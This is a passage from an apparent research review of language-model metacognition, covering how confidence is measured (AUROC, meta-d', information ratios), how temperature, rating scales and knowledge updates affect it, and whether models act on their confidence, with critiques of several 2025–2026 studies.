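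The reported agreement also casts doubt on the value of 0.65. It appears to be 48.97% for the final model, which was right 51.09% of the time and so would reach 48.91% by always saying no. A type 2 d' of 0.65 fits these figures only if the model said yes to about one in a thousand of its right answers and even fewer of its wrong ones, in which case a handful of yeses would determine the result. TriviaQA and the other real question sets provide much stronger evidence than this test.

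### Token probability and open questions

*Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) measured whether the probability a model assigns to an answer indicates whether the answer is right. Two Llama 3 8B models, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B each answered 5,000 questions from TriviaQA and 3,000 from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, at seven settings of randomness, for a total of 224,000 answers. A model's confidence in an answer was the average log probability of the answer's tokens.

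Since meta-d' doesn't suit open questions, Cacioli used a ratio from information theory:

information ratio = I(correctness; confidence) / H(correctness)

H is the uncertainty about whether an answer is right before anyone looks at the model's confidence, and I is how much the confidence reduces that uncertainty. In the invented example with ten questions, Model A has a ratio I/H of 1 because its confidence removes all doubt, and Model B has a ratio of 0. Researchers can calculate the ratio without assuming normal curves, but they have to sort confidence into groups, here eight of equal size at the standard setting.

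| Model | Accuracy, TriviaQA | Information ratio, TriviaQA | AUROC, TriviaQA | Information ratio, Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Base | .478 | .300 | .847 | .145 |
| Mistral 7B | .560 | .206 | .792 | .085 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | .584 | .263 | .833 | .157 |
| Gemma 2 9B | .627 | .151 | .760 | .108 |

On TriviaQA, Llama 3 8B Base's confidence removed 30% of the uncertainty about whether its answers were right, twice as much as Gemma's. Cacioli describes Gemma's confidence as the least informative on both question sets, but Mistral has the lowest ratio on Natural Questions. The ratio ranks the models in the same order as AUROC. It does not correct for task performance the way M does, because H depends only on the share of right answers, not on how much evidence the model had.

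The first version of the study, published in March 2026, reported that the less accurate a model was, the more informative its confidence was. The July revision withdraws this claim because the program that marked the answers had made systematic mistakes. It often rejected right answers when they appeared inside longer sentences, and Mistral wrote many such sentences. Marking the answers again with a new program raised Mistral's accuracy by 13 points and lowered its information ratio from .328 to .206, moving it from first place to third. In a sample from seven models, human judges found that 18% of the answers the new program rejected were still right, so small differences between models may come from the marking.

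The larger differences matter when a system keeps only the answers with the highest confidence. Keeping the top half raises the accuracy of Llama 3 8B Base from 47.8% to 74.0% and Gemma's from 62.7% to 80.1%. Gemma remains more accurate but gains less. For every model, confidence was least informative on science and technology, so a single overall score can hide subjects where confidence does little to identify wrong answers.

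### Temperature and the decision criterion

Temperature is the setting that controls how random a model's choice of tokens is. If z is the model's raw score for a token, the token's probability at temperature T is

p = exp(z / T) / sum of exp(z / T) over all tokens

A low temperature makes the most probable token even more likely, and a high one evens out the probabilities. Changing the temperature resembles rewarding people more for hits in an experiment, which shifts their decision criterion but not their sensitivity.

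*LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) tested whether temperature has the same effect, using 168,000 answers from the two Llama models and Mistral. The preregistered prediction was that the criterion would move with temperature while AUROC stayed within .016 of its original value. The criterion moved, but AUROC also rose by between .071 and .146 from the lowest temperature to the highest. For Llama 3 8B Base on TriviaQA, AUROC rose from .751 to .857 while accuracy fell from 59% to 34%.

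Changing the temperature therefore doesn't change only the criterion. In a human experiment, the test item stays the same when the rewards change, but a higher temperature can lead the model to a different answer, which may differ in confidence and correctness. The models also never decided whether to accept an answer. The criterion in this analysis only describes where their probabilities fell relative to cut-offs that the researcher chose.

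The two analyses differ on how much sensitivity changes with temperature. The later study reused these answers but corrected the marks, added Gemma and grouped confidence differently. In its analysis, the information ratio stayed nearly constant between temperatures of 0.3 and 1 for three of the four models and rose clearly only for Llama 3 8B Base. The later analysis is more reliable on this point, because a human check found that the earlier marking program had rejected 30% of the right answers, but it covers a narrower range of temperatures.

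Cacioli's statistical models also assume that confidence is normally distributed among both right and wrong answers, though the spread may differ between the two. For Llama 3 8B Base on TriviaQA, one method estimated the ratio of the wrong-answer spread to the right-answer spread at .78, which would mean that confidence varied more among right answers. A direct fit to the same data gave 1.17, which would mean the opposite, and the later study found 1.18. Claims about the shape of a model's confidence are therefore less certain than the finding that its right answers usually have higher probabilities.

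Instructions about risk come closer to the human manipulation. When Servajean and Servajean told models that one of two answers would have serious consequences if wrong, the models usually gave that answer less often, and GPT-5 did so in every task. But in some conditions GPT-5's ability to tell the alternatives apart also changed, by up to 41%, so the instructions did not always change only its criterion.

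### The choice of confidence scale

When a model states its confidence as a number, the scale can affect the result. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, tested six main models on general knowledge, mathematics and common misconceptions. On the usual 0–100 scale, each model used only 15 to 28 different numbers, and its three most common made up 78% to 92% of its confidence ratings. GPT-5.2 most often reported 95, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reported 100 for 68% of its answers.

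Because of these habits, right and wrong answers often get the same rating. The habits also persisted on unfamiliar scales. When the scale ran from 3 to 38, multiples of five still made up at least 58% of each model's ratings, and up to 21% of a model's ratings fell well outside the permitted range. When the lowest rating was 60, the models' ratings clustered near the top instead of spreading over the new range.

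Dai and Wang recommend a scale from 0 to 20. Compared with the 0–100 scale, it raised their efficiency ratio from .92 to .95 for GPT-5.2 and from .82 to .89 for Llama 4 Maverick, and it gave the best result for every model. They call this ratio meta-d'/d', but they calculate both parts from the same comparison of confidence with correctness, so it isn't the standard M. Changing the scale also changes the test as well as the model's answers, because they count confidence as high when it exceeds 90% or 95% of the scale. With the 90% cut-off, only a 10 counts as high on a 0–10 scale, while every number from 91 to 100 does on the 0–100 scale.

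Some of the averages are also hard to reconcile. Gemini was right on 79% of the answers it rated 100 and on 78% of all its answers, so a rating of 100 was hardly informative. With more than two thirds of its answers tied at 100, its AUROC could not be much above .6, but the reported value is .79. The preference for a few round numbers is better supported than the advantage of the 0–20 scale. Other researchers could check that advantage by computing AUROC for each scale.

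### Comparing measures on the same answers

Token probability, stated confidence and agreement among repeated answers can rank the same answers differently. The five answers in this invented example show how.

| Answer | Token probability | Stated confidence | Repeated samples that agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | .90 | 95% | 10 of 10 |
| Right, with several possible wordings | .35 | 95% | 9 of 10 |
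| Right | .70 | 90% | 7 of 10 |
| Wrong, a common misconception | .60 | 95% | 9 of 10 |
| Wrong, a guess | .30 | 90% | 3 of 10 |
| AUROC | .83 | .58 | .75 |

Stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones poorly here because it takes only two values. Token probability undervalues the answer that has several wordings, because each wording gets only part of the probability. Agreement avoids this problem if the researcher counts different wordings as the same answer, but it gives a high score to an error that the model makes consistently. It also requires ten runs per question instead of one.

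Steyvers and Peters cite a 2024 study by Xiong and colleagues as evidence that token probability usually separates right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence does. They do not rank agreement against these two measures. The models in the 2024 study are now old, and the ranking may not hold for models that developers have since trained to reason or to report uncertainty.

Park and colleagues recorded both the printed yes or no and the token probability behind it for the same questions, which allows a newer comparison of these two measures. Before training, the probability was clearly more informative than the printed answer in the 1.5B model, but only slightly more informative in the 3B model and about equally informative in the 7B model of the same series. After training, the probability's advantage nearly disappeared.

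Token probability also depends on wording, a weakness that comparisons of a model's own answers can hide. Cacioli had models score right answers from the answer key and their own wrong answers. In most conditions, the probabilities did not separate the two. When randomly chosen wrong answers replaced the models' own errors, the models strongly favoured the right answers, with a sensitivity of 1.7 to 3.4 in units like those of d'. The models' own errors were in wording to which they assigned high probability, and the answers in the key often were not. A high token probability can therefore mean that an answer is right, that it is a familiar error, or only that the model would naturally phrase it that way.

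## Whether confidence changes when memory changes

A model is usually more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones, but this could happen even if its confidence depended only on how familiar a question looks, rather than on what it has stored. A stronger test is to find a question the model can't answer, teach it the answer, and ask again in the same words. Since the wording and topic stay the same, they can't explain a rise in confidence.

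The test also needs similar questions whose answers the researcher doesn't teach, because training can change a model's confidence in all its answers. If training raises average confidence from 40% to 80% on the taught questions and from 40% to 75% on the untaught ones, only 5 points of the 40-point rise reflect the new facts.

### Teaching facts without training the judgment

Fu and colleagues taught trivia answers to Llama 3.1 8B and six sizes of Qwen2.5. As in their experiments with added text, they measured confidence with J, the model's relative probability of "yes" when asked whether it can answer a question. They computed the AUROC of this score. In another condition, they taught the facts before training the model on examples of the correct "yes" or "no".

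| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after facts | AUROC before | AUROC after facts | AUROC after facts, then judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 20% | 22% | .519 | .503 | .730 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 35% | 41% | .529 | .494 | .777 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 39% | 51% | .739 | .519 | .790 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 53% | 60% | .724 | .682 | .824 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 66% | 72% | .762 | .766 | .830 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 68% | 72% | .819 | .793 | .839 |
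| Llama 3.1 8B | 74% | 76% | .672 | .634 | .735 |

After training on the facts, all seven models were more accurate, but AUROC fell in six. The 3B model changed most. Before training, it answered yes for 32% of the questions it got right and 8% of those it got wrong. Afterwards, it did so for 14% and 18%, so a "yes" had become weak evidence of a wrong answer. Its accuracy had risen by 12 points, but it still answered yes for only about one question in six.

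The other falls are less impressive. The two smallest models were already close to chance, so their AUROCs had little room to fall. Those of the remaining three fell by between .026 and .042, and the standard error of an AUROC with 1,000 test questions is almost .02. A separate set of runs supports the general finding but not the exact sizes of the falls. In those runs, the 7B model's AUROC fell from .735 to .592 and Llama's from .646 to about .5, while the 14B model's again rose slightly.

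Training the judgment afterwards brought every model above its starting AUROC and kept most of the gain in accuracy, but it didn't always produce a sensible cut-off between yes and no. The 14B model reached an AUROC of .830 but still said yes to 79% of the questions it got wrong. The method also failed in two Llama 2 models, whose AUROC stayed at .5.

Fu and colleagues don't specify whether they trained these models on the test questions, and accuracy gains of 2 to 12 points look small for questions that a model has just studied. If the questions were new to the models, the gains may have come from learning how to phrase a trivia answer. The fall in AUROC would then show that training damaged the models' confidence judgments, rather than that those judgments failed to reflect newly learned facts.

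### Two channels

In the main experiment, Fu and colleagues taught Qwen2.5 7B the answers to 5,000 questions and kept another 1,000 untaught for testing. Ordinary training raised accuracy on the taught questions from 68% to 87%, but AUROC on them fell from .70 to .46. Accuracy on the untaught questions dropped from 67% to 55%, so this training also did some harm to the model's older knowledge.

Their own method uses two "channels", which are separate sets of small adjustments added to the model's original weights. One set stores new facts and the other adjusts the judgment. Training has three stages:

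1. **Facts.** The model writes 32 answers to each question. If it writes "I think the author was Charlotte Brontë, because she wrote English classics" about *Pride and Prejudice*, a program changes the name to Jane Austen and leaves the rest alone. The model then trains only on the words of the answer, which disturbs its other behaviour less.
2. **Judgment.** The program saves copies of the model as it learns and checks which questions each copy can answer. It then trains the second set of adjustments to predict this. The correct judgment of one question may be "no" for an early copy and "yes" for a later one, so the wording of the question is not enough to predict it.
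3. **Both together.** The model writes some reasoning, judges whether it can answer, and then either answers or explains why it can't. A right answer to a question within its knowledge earns 2 points, and a wrong answer to one beyond its knowledge costs 2. A good explanation for declining earns half a point, and declining a question that it could have answered costs 1.

On the untaught questions, AUROC started at .69, fell to .60 after the first stage, and rose to .77 after the second and .81 after the third. Repeated runs gave nearly the same AUROCs. Accuracy on these questions hardly changed. An existing method of confidence training also reached .81 on the original model, so the two-channel method mainly restores, after an update, the AUROC that can be reached without an update.

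The error rates that Fu and colleagues report also make it possible to check whether confidence rose for the taught facts. If *a* is accuracy, *o* the share of right answers with a "no", and *i* the share of wrong answers with a "yes", then

share of "yes" = a(1 − o) + (1 − a)i

For the taught questions before training, this is .680 × .891 + .320 × .653 = .81.

| Stage | Taught: correct | Taught: "yes" | Untaught: correct | Untaught: "yes" |
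|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 68% | 81% | 67% | 81% |
| After learning the facts | 97% | 68% | 68% | 68% |
| After training the judgment | 97% | 79% | 70% | 71% |
| After training both together | 96% | 74% | 69% | 70% |

After learning the facts, the model could answer 29% more of the taught questions, but it said "yes" to fewer of them when asked whether it knew the answer. Its "yes" answers fell by the same amount for taught and untaught questions, so its yes/no judgments at this stage show no sign of reflecting the new knowledge.

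Training the judgment helped, but less than the AUROC suggests. After that training, the model answered "yes" to 8 percentage points more of the taught questions than of the untaught ones, although accuracy differed by 27 points. After the final stage, the difference in "yes" answers was only 4 points. Fu and colleagues computed AUROC within each set, comparing taught questions only with other taught questions, so it doesn't measure the difference between the sets. The percentages count every score above .5 as a "yes", so the average scores may have moved further apart than the table shows.

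Fu and colleagues also applied one trained judgment, unchanged, to successive copies of the model as it learned. AUROC stayed above .80 throughout, but with later copies the judgment was increasingly yes for untaught questions that the model got wrong. The judgment may have tracked how far training had gone, so that confidence rose generally, without detecting which facts the training had added. Researchers could test this by comparing J for taught and untaught questions of the same difficulty at every stage. Park and colleagues' experiment with fictional facts lacked a similar control.

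Later updates also weakened a judgment trained earlier. Fu and colleagues taught a model three batches of facts in turn. When they did not retrain the judgment after the first batch, its AUROC on untaught questions fell from .80 to .78 and then .75, and the proportion of yes judgments on questions that the model got wrong rose from 46% to 69% and then 75%. When they retrained it after each batch, AUROC stayed at about .80 and the proportion after the third batch was 20%. The model's accuracy on the untaught questions changed by less than two points, so the old judgment became worse even where knowledge had hardly changed. After updating a model, a developer can't rely on a confidence test done before the update.

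Fu and colleagues also tried MEMIT, a method that edits chosen facts directly in a model's weights. It raised accuracy on 200 edited facts from 3.5% to 64%, while AUROC fell from .594 to .553. That fall is weak evidence, because the AUROC before editing was based on only seven right answers and has a standard error of about .11.

### Where in the network the judgment forms

A language model processes text in layers, each of which takes the activations from the layer before and changes them. To find the layers that matter for the judgment, Fu and colleagues used causal tracing, which works as follows:

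1. They give the model a question, such as one about Australia's capital, ask whether it can answer, and record its judgment and all its activations.
2. They run it again after corrupting the activations for the subject, "Australia", so that the judgment changes.
3. They repeat the corrupted run, but put the original activations back at one layer and one position in the prompt.
4. They measure how far the original judgment returns, and then try the next layer.

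Suppose J is .90 in the normal run and .40 in the corrupted one. If restoring one layer's activations raises J to .80, those activations carry most of the information the judgment depends on. If J rises only to .45, they carry little of that information.

In Qwen2.5 7B, the judgment returned most fully at layer 20 or 21 of 28, under six wordings of the yes/no question. The peak was also about two-thirds of the way through the network in the other Qwen2.5 sizes. Meng and colleagues (2022) had located stored facts earlier, about one-third of the way through. Fu and colleagues contrast the two findings and suggest that the judgment is a separate, later step that evaluates the model's knowledge.

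The two figures are not directly comparable, because Meng and colleagues studied the recall of facts in GPT models, whereas Fu and colleagues studied yes/no judgments in Qwen models. The effect of each layer also depends on the position in the prompt. In an additional analysis of Qwen2.5 models of six sizes, restoring activations within the question had its main effect in the early and middle layers, and only the positions after the question showed the late peak. The judgment therefore also depends on early layers, at the positions within the question.

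A late peak may also have little to do with self-knowledge. By the late layers, the activations at the end of the prompt may already contain the answer the model is about to give, so restoring them would restore almost any answer. Fu and colleagues found the late effect in both correct and incorrect judgments, which fits this explanation. An unrelated yes/no question, such as whether Australia is an island, would be a useful control. If restoring the activations at layer 20 also restored the answer to that question, the peak would only show where the model settles on "yes" or "no".

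One comparison does use a single model, Qwen2.5 7B. Training it on facts mostly changed the weights in its early and middle layers, while training its judgment mostly changed those in the late layers. This makes the proposed separation more plausible, but the layers that training changes may not be the ones where the untrained model stores or evaluates a fact. Tracing both the answer and the judgment for the same questions in the same model would test the separation more directly.

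### Judging after some reasoning

Like new knowledge, a model's own reasoning can change the information it has available when it judges a question, because the text it has written becomes part of its context. Fu and colleagues had Qwen2.5 7B write out solutions to mathematics problems, then showed it increasing amounts of each solution and asked whether it could solve the problem.

The model's judgments became more extreme as it saw more of its reasoning. J moved towards 1 for problems where the final judgment was "yes" and towards 0 where it was "no". J also predicted the final judgment increasingly well. That result doesn't measure accuracy, because a model that became steadily more certain of a wrong judgment would produce the same result.

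Fu and colleagues also compared J with the correctness of the solutions to 440 problems, this time using the version of the model with a trained judgment.

| Reasoning shown | AUROC | Average J for correct solutions minus average J for incorrect ones |
|---|---|---|
| None | .60 | .05 |
| 25% | .66 | .09 |
| 50% | .67 | .10 |
| 75% | .74 | .15 |
| All | .91 | .32 |

So the judgments became more accurate as well as more extreme. The largest improvement came with the last quarter of the text, which usually contains the answer. By then the model is judging a finished solution, so its confidence is no longer a feeling of knowing. The text may also contain obvious signs of failure, such as a contradiction or a calculation that makes no progress. Any reader could use these signs, so having a different model judge the same solutions would show how much of the improvement comes from them. The improvement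 may also be smaller for questions with no steps to check, such as who played bass in a band, than for these mathematics problems.

### Predicting what will be remembered

In a judgment of learning, a person who has just studied an item predicts whether she will remember it later. Psychologists then test her and compare the result with her prediction. She may still recall every item when she makes her predictions, so she has to judge how long each memory will last as well as how easily it comes to mind now.

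Markus Huff and Elanur Ulakçı asked people and three OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, for judgments of learning about pairs of sentences. People's judgments predicted their own memory for the sentences, but none of the models' judgments predicted human memory nearly as well. The models date from 2023 and 2024, but a more important limitation is that they were predicting someone else's memory, while the people were predicting their own. People could notice that a sentence had confused them, whereas the models had to guess from the text what would confuse a reader.

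*To Words and Beyond* (2026) extends this work to somewhat newer models, including Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 32B. The models were instructed to act as experts in psycholinguistics and rate the memorability of English words or sentences from 0 to 1. These ratings again concern human memory, so a model could become excellent at them by learning which words people find striking, without having any information about its own memory.

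A model can make a real judgment of learning only about something it can forget, which rules out a study list in the prompt. Researchers could instead train a model on invented facts, ask it which ones it expects to retain, and then train it on unrelated text before testing it. As with the feeling of knowing, they would have to compare its predictions with those of another model that had seen the facts but not learned them.

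### Confidence after a completed test

People also revise their confidence after trying a task. Someone who expects to get 15 of 20 questions right, and then struggles with most of them, will usually lower her estimate even before she sees her score. In *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025) compared people with chatbots in five studies, which used predictions of football games and other future events, a drawing game and factual questions. They conclude that the chatbots did not consistently update their confidence judgments from experience.

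Their football study shows why an accurate average estimate is not evidence of such updating. From November 2023 to January 2024, ChatGPT-3.5 predicted the winners of American football games each week and then estimated how many predictions would prove correct. It was right 66.4% of the time and estimated 67.1% on average. But its weekly estimates had a standard deviation of only 2.2 percentage points, compared with 12.5 for its accuracy, so it was giving nearly the same estimate every week. That was reasonable, because it made its estimates before the games were played, and with about 14 games a week, chance alone produces a standard deviation of 12 or 13 points in accuracy.

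The drawing game and the factual questions are better tests because the chatbot has finished the task before it makes its second estimate. Even then, it has less information than a person would about how well it did. Cash and colleagues presume that it lacks cues such as the feeling of struggling to remember an answer. The conversation contains its answers but not their marks or token probabilities. The chatbot could still reread the answers and judge each one, so a failure to revise its estimate may mean that it did not look back at them, rather than that it had no information about them.

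This evidence is also old. Cash and colleagues tested the free versions of chatbots available at the time, starting with ChatGPT-3.5 and Google's Bard and adding Claude models for the last two studies. They published the results in July 2025, so the results are weak evidence about the chatbots of late 2026, many of which reason at length before they answer. The mathematics results from Fu and colleagues show that a model can usefully change its judgment after seeing its own work, at least when its developers have trained that judgment. Repeating the drawing and factual studies with current models would show whether chatbots now do this without special training.

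### Declining to answer

A model's confidence is of little use unless the model acts on it. Psychologists distinguish monitoring, which is assessing one's own thinking, from control, which is using that assessment to guide behaviour. Liu and colleagues base their survey on this distinction. So far, this section has covered only monitoring.

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested whether GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek and Qwen use their confidence to decide whether to answer. The models first answered 1,000 factual questions with four options each. The researchers recorded the probability of the chosen option and rescaled it to match the models' accuracy on other questions. They then asked the same questions with a fifth option, declining to answer. The prompt warned that some questions might have no correct answer,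 although all of them had one.

GPT-4o declined to answer 56.6% of the questions. An extra 10 points of confidence in the first round lowered its probability of declining in the second by about 12 points. It was equally likely to answer or decline at a confidence of about 77%. Confidence predicted its choices about ten times as strongly as the question's difficulty, its topic, or how easily a search could find relevant information. The other three models showed the same general pattern. Kumaran and colleagues left out a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, because it declined so rarely.

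GPT-4o still made poor use of its confidence. Its accuracy rose only from 63.7% on all questions to 69.1% on those it chose to answer. Yet its confidence had an AUROC of .90 on a separate set of questions. If the confidence scores for right and wrong answers follow normal curves of equal width, keeping the same number of answers but choosing the most confident ones would have raised accuracy to over 90%.

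Stated confidence also helped to predict when the models would decline to answer, even after Kumaran and colleagues controlled for token probability. This was true even though stated confidence was worse than token probability at separating right answers from wrong ones. It suggests that the decision to decline draws on some of the same information as stated confidence, whether or not that information is accurate.

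### Changing confidence from the inside

Confidence and declining could be correlated because something else causes both, so Kumaran and colleagues also changed Gemma's activations directly. From the questions Gemma had answered correctly, they chose 25 on which it strongly preferred an answer over declining and 25 on which the preference was weak. They took the difference between the two groups' average activations as a "high-confidence" direction. They then added this direction to Gemma's activations, or subtracted it from them, while Gemma worked on 500 other questions.

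Gemma declined 28.2% of the questions with no push, 66.5% with the strongest push towards low confidence, and 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence. Its accuracy on the questions it answered was 59.2% under the low-confidence push and 53.7% under the high-confidence push. The push therefore changed how often Gemma answered, and the additional answers were somewhat less likely to be right.

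Kumaran and colleagues estimate that about 67% of the effect came from a shift of confidence between declining and the real answers, and 26% from a change in how Gemma turned confidence into a choice. The larger share is partly a result of how they defined confidence. Their measure included the probability of the fifth option, which was to decline, and a model that picks its most probable option will decline more often whenever that probability rises. The direction has a similar problem. They built it from questions that differed in how inclined Gemma was to choose the fifth option, so it may represent a readiness to decline as much as doubt about a fact. A direction taken from the first round, which had no fifth option, would separate doubt from readiness to decline.

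In a final experiment, they told the models to decline whenever their confidence was below a given threshold. GPT-4o declined more often as the threshold rose, but it was far too cautious. Its point of indifference fitted the formula

threshold = 1.80 × confidence − 97.6

with both quantities in percentage points. At a confidence of 80%, it was as likely to decline as to answer when the threshold was only 46%, although the instruction told it to answer. Gemma almost ignored the original instruction. Kumaran and colleagues had another model write 20 paraphrases and used the one that made Gemma decline most reliably at a threshold of 100%.

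### Confidence and effort

In *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It*, Cao, Qin and colleagues (2026) studied a different kind of action, namely how long a model reasons. They asked nine models how likely they were to solve a problem, had them try it, and then asked how likely the answer was to be right. They call the second rating a judgment of learning, though it is confidence in a finished answer, not a prediction of later memory. Both ratings were higher for problems that the models got right. But the models did not consistently reason for longer, or for less time, when they were unsure.

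The researchers then built a program that acts on the ratings. It learns from 100 separate problems which combinations of the two ratings usually accompany a wrong answer. When a new problem produces such a combination, the program makes the model try again. The model is shown its earlier answers and its reasons for doubt, but not its earlier reasoning. If there are several attempts, a final step chooses one of them.

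With this program, Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 56.9% of 1,859 problems in science, programming and visual reasoning, compared with 48.3% in single attempts. Part of the gain comes from making more attempts, since a simpler method that always made four attempts and combined them reached 53.7%. That method cost $1.42 per question, while the program averaged 2.4 attempts and $0.78. The ratings therefore seem to have helped the program make extra attempts on the problems that needed them.

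The two studies are compatible because they concern different actions. In the study by Kumaran and colleagues, the prompt gave the model the option to decline, and the model chose with a single token. In the study by Cao, Qin and colleagues, nobody asked the models to adjust their effort, and any adjustment had to extend over a long chain of reasoning. A model's confidence could influence an explicit choice even if the model hasn't learned to work harder when it is unsure.

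Reasoning length is also a doubtful measure of whether a model acts on its confidence. It makes sense to reason briefly about easy or hopeless problems and longer about those in between. A model that did this perfectly could reason for the same average length whether its confidence was high or low.

A model may not use its confidence even when it is given an explicit choice. Hou and colleagues had 54 models judge whether strings of letters followed a hidden grammar and then bet one or two sweets on each answer. Thirty-seven models always made the same bet. One of them, Gemma 3 27B, was right 86.7% of the time and always bet one sweet, although changing its activations had made the same model much more or less willing to answer questions. Hou and colleagues retested 51 models with the bets labelled A and B, swapping which letter stood for which bet. Thirty of these models chose the same letter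 at least 90% of the time, whichever bet it stood for.

The models' confidence was still useful on another of the battery's tasks, a set of general knowledge questions. Token probabilities had an AUROC of .763 in the 41 models for which Hou and colleagues could best measure them, slightly better than people's ratings. Whether a model's confidence affects its behaviour evidently depends on the form of the choice, including the labels of the options, so a result with one format can't show whether it does so in general.

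To compare declining to answer with thinking longer, researchers could give one reasoning model both the option to decline and unlimited room to think, then raise or lower its confidence by intervening on its internal state. If low confidence made the model decline more but not think longer, that would confirm that confidence affects the two differently. Kumaran and colleagues note that nobody yet knows whether this kind of intervention works when a model's uncertainty is spread over a long chain of reasoning.

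## What a human-like result shows about how a model works

Kumaran and colleagues studied how Gemma works by changing its activations, but most experiments adapted from psychology only compare models' answers with people's. For example, GPT-4.1, like people, accepts more re-paired facts when their elements appear in many other facts. This similarity does not by itself show that the model's memory works like a person's. That conclusion relies on the inference that if people show an effect because of a certain mental process, a model that shows the same effect has a similar process.

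### Where the inference can fail

Psychologists often disagree about what causes a human result. Cao and colleagues describe two explanations for why people who have studied "bed", "rest" and "dream" wrongly remember seeing "sleep". One is that the studied words activate the idea of sleep, which people then mistake for a memory of the word. The other is that people store the general meaning of a list separately from its exact words, and rely on the meaning when their memory for the words is weak. Until psychologists know which process people use, we can't say that a model that also accepts "sleep" as a studied word shares it.

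Different mechanisms can also produce the same effect. One program might store only the average meaning of a list and accept any word close to that average. Another might store every word exactly but sometimes skip the search and guess from the topic. After a list of words related to sleep, both would accept "sleep" more often than "copper".

A difference between how models and people behave is evidence of different mechanisms only if their tasks were equivalent. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026), which tests how models choose between standard and premium products, argues that different behaviour implies different mechanisms, although similar behaviour does not imply shared ones. The first part of that claim is too strong, because two people with the same kind of memory will perform differently if only one of them can see the list. For example, models had more trouble with the latest values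 of a key than with the first, the reverse of the usual human pattern, but nobody gave people the same lists.

A model may also have learned the human pattern from human text, whether or not its training data included the published experiment. *Representation Without Control* (2026) discusses the realization effect, in which people take more risks after a loss on paper than after a loss they have made final, for instance by selling. In the experiment, only the wording indicates whether the loss is final. A model could therefore respond to the wording as people do without tracking gains and losses in the way thought to explain the human effect.

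Rewording the material is one check on this. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) reports that models' agreement with people about moral scenarios did not consistently hold when the scenarios were reworded. The paper disputes the claims made for Centaur, a model that Binz and colleagues trained on the results of psychology experiments to predict human behaviour, though Centaur's answers correlated with people's better than those of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini. The same check applies to tests of memory. If a model showed a fan effect only for sentences of the form "The doctor is in the park", the effect would probably come from that wording.

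### Several matches together

Someone who infers a human-like mechanism from human-like results can reply that, although one match is weak evidence, several different matches rule out many other explanations. For example, a model's responses might change in proportion to the fan (the number of facts linked to a concept), its errors might be the same kinds that people make, and both results might hold for invented names that can't have appeared in its training data.

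Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has a human-like process, or odds of 1 to 4. If an effect is 1.5 times as likely in a model with that process as in one without it, seeing the effect raises the chance to 27%. Three results that are each three times as likely with the process as without it would multiply the odds by 27 and raise the chance to 87%. But multiplying them this way is valid only if the results are independent under each hypothesis. If a rival explanation predicts all three results, they aren't evidence against that explanation.

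Cao and colleagues' large fan experiment comes closest to meeting this standard. It combined graded levels of fan with newly generated names, and compared GPT-4.1's errors with human data. The model's results favoured global matching, in which familiarity adds up over the whole list. The human results were mixed, so the experiment doesn't show that people and GPT-4.1 share a mechanism.

The design of transformers also gives a reason to expect global matching, regardless of how human memory works. Attention, the operation by which a transformer uses earlier text, compares the current token with every earlier one and returns a mixture weighted by similarity. Cao and colleagues point out that this is mathematically equivalent to one step of a modern Hopfield network, a model of associative memory. They add that human memory seems adapted to predicting which information a person will need, while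 a language model learns to predict the next token. If so, people and models may behave alike because they solve similar problems, much as sharks and dolphins have similar shapes because both swim.

Cao and colleagues themselves claim only similar behaviour, and use the human experiments as a "behavioral diagnostic lens". *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) separates three kinds of claim that such research can make, each requiring more evidence than the one before:

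- **Describing a model's behaviour**, such as GPT-4.1's rising false alarms.
- **Using a model in place of people**, for instance as a simulated student who forgets what real students forget.
- **Explaining human thought**, by arguing that the process inside the model resembles the one in people.

Hou and colleagues also conclude that an effect shared by people and models does not establish a shared mechanism. Lures in the n-back task mislead both, but people said "match" to true matches 37 percentage points more often than to lures, while models did so only 5 points more often.

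A description of a model's behaviour is useful even without a claim about mechanism. A developer who knows that false alarms rise with fan could make the model quote the relevant line before it answers, then repeat the experiment to see whether false alarms fall. The developer doesn't need to know why people make the same error.

### Removing one of a model's two memories

When two explanations predict the same answers, researchers can sometimes decide between them by intervening inside the model. For example, after reading a list of words related to "sleep", most of the larger chatbots answer that "sleep" was not on the list. They may have no internal signal of familiarity based on meaning, or they may have one but override it by checking the list.

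*What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) studied hybrid models, which carry information forward in two ways. Like ordinary transformers, they keep a separate record of each earlier token in a key–value cache that attention can search. They also have recurrent layers, which compress the text so far into a fixed-size state that they update with every token.

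The researchers had a model read a text and saved its cache and recurrent state. They then asked a question with both in place, with only the cache, or with only the recurrent state, keeping the text, the question and the weights the same.

In the four main models, the cache and the recurrent state did different jobs. With only the cache, the models looked up values in a small dictionary with 64% to 99% accuracy, but with only the recurrent state they never succeeded. They followed an instruction such as "Answer only in French" 61% to 79% of the time with only the recurrent state, but at most 5% of the time with only the cache. With only its cache, Qwen3.5-9B could usually name the required language when asked, but hardly ever answered in it.

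For false recognition, the models read lists of 8 to 10 related words and had to say whether a given word was on the list. With both stores in place, they accepted no words that were missing from the list, whether related or unrelated. With only the recurrent state, they accepted the following shares of these words.

| Model | Related word, not on the list | Unrelated word, not on the list | Word on the list |
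|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | .87 | .10 | .98 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | .89 | .01 | .93 |
| Falcon-H1-3B | .45 | .00 | .72 |
| Falcon-H1-7B | .99 | .18 | .99 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, one run | .29 | .01 | .48 |
| Falcon-H1-34B, one run | .72 | .00 | 1.00 |

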